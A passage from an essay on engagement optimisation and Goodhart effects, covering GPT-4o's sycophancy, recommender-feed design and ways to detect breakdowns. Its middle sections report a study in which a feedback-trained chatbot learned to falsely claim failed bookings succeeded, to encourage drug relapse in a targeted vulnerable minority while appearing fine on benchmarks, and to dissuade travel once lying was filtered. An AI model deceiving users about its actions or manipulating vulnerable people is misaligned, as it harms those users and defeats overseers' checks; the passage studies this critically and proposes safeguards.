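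This account does not require users to be strategic. People may have sincerely liked each flattering answer, much as the viewer in the two-selves model sincerely reached for the next video. OpenAI said in its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also adapt its answers to each user, so optimisation may harm only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that these users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model had already had safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

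In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but its booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. They tended to respond badly when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to go back to drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call *gameable*, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

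When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm, even when these data made up 75% of the total. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

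These results show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it happens. The users were language models, and their descriptions portrayed the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also occurred without such explicit hints, and they found similar harmful behaviour in larger models. Their experiment reverses the usual problem of strategic users, because the users give sincere feedback and the learner's system changes its own behaviour to get better feedback from them.

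### Keeping engagement within limits

Defenders of engagement can answer that these failures come from optimising one signal too hard. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on imperfect versions of a true reward in a wide range of small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the imperfect rewards, so it is not an estimate for social media. They also derive a method that provably avoids the decline by stopping optimisation in time. To use such a method, a platform would need some idea of how far engagement departs from value.

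A simpler precaution is to cap the signal. In the example with power-law errors, videos that scored above 20 were worth 0.52 on average. If the platform treated all scores above 2 as equal and chose at random among those videos, its choices would be worth 0.71 on average. Finding a good cap still requires some independent evidence of value, but only for a sample of videos.

Mixing engagement with other signals can also work. The Facebook Reels test showed that a platform can use survey answers to improve its ranking without losing engagement. On Bluesky, the researchers tried a third feed that demoted people who post unusually often and favoured constructive posts over toxic ones. Northwestern University reports that this feed reduced toxic content compared with the engagement-based one, and that after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Milli and colleagues found that the in-group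 bias of their survey-based Twitter feed largely disappeared when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility to opponents.

However, GPT-4o's reward was already a mixture, and it failed when the balance changed. Giving engagement a small weight does little to protect against very large errors in the engagement score. Suppose a platform ranks videos with a 20% weight on engagement and an 80% weight on a quality rating from 0 to 1. A worthless video (quality 0) with an engagement score of 20 gets 4 points, while an excellent video (quality 1) with an engagement score of 2 gets 1.2. If engagement is capped at 2, the worthless video gets 0.4 and the excellent one still gets 1.2.

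The platform also needs a *holdout measure*, which it doesn't use to train the system or to choose between versions. If engineers try to improve the scores on a survey question every week, those scores will eventually become another target. Engineers can still use the scores as a warning if they respond to a drop by finding out what went wrong instead of adjusting the system until the scores recover.

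### Catching a breakdown early

The most direct check is to ask people to rate a random sample of items at different levels of engagement. If items in the top 10% average 3.6 out of 5, those in the top 1% average 3.8 and those in the top 0.1% average 3.2, the platform is selecting too hard. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 400 answers at each level are usually enough to detect a difference of 0.2. The platform should also look at the items with the largest gaps between engagement and ratings. If these are mostly its worst items, it may be in the more dangerous case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe.

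Users' ratings depend on when they are asked. Someone whose chatbot wrongly says their flight is booked will give a thumbs-up at the time, but a very different rating after discovering the error at the airport. Asking a small random group of users again after a day or a month would reveal errors that immediate ratings miss. The company could also check the chatbot's claims, for example by comparing what it said about bookings with the booking system's records.

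Averages can hide harm to a minority. If satisfaction falls from 80% to 30% among 2% of users, the overall figure drops by only one percentage point, and a small improvement for everyone else would cancel it out. If the chatbot manipulates those users, their ratings may even go up. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, which contain the cues that public benchmarks lack. A company could also ask its chatbot the same question with different user profiles and look for advice that changes when it shouldn't.

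Producers' responses are the hardest to detect, because ordinary experiments are too small to provoke them. If a platform tests a new ranking rule on 1% of its users, creators still earn nearly all their views under the old rule and have no reason to change what they make. The test therefore measures how the new rule ranks existing content, not the content that creators would make in response to it. To measure that response, the platform would have to apply the rule to everyone in some randomly chosen regions or subject areas, wait several months, and compare the quality of new content there with that of new content elsewhere.
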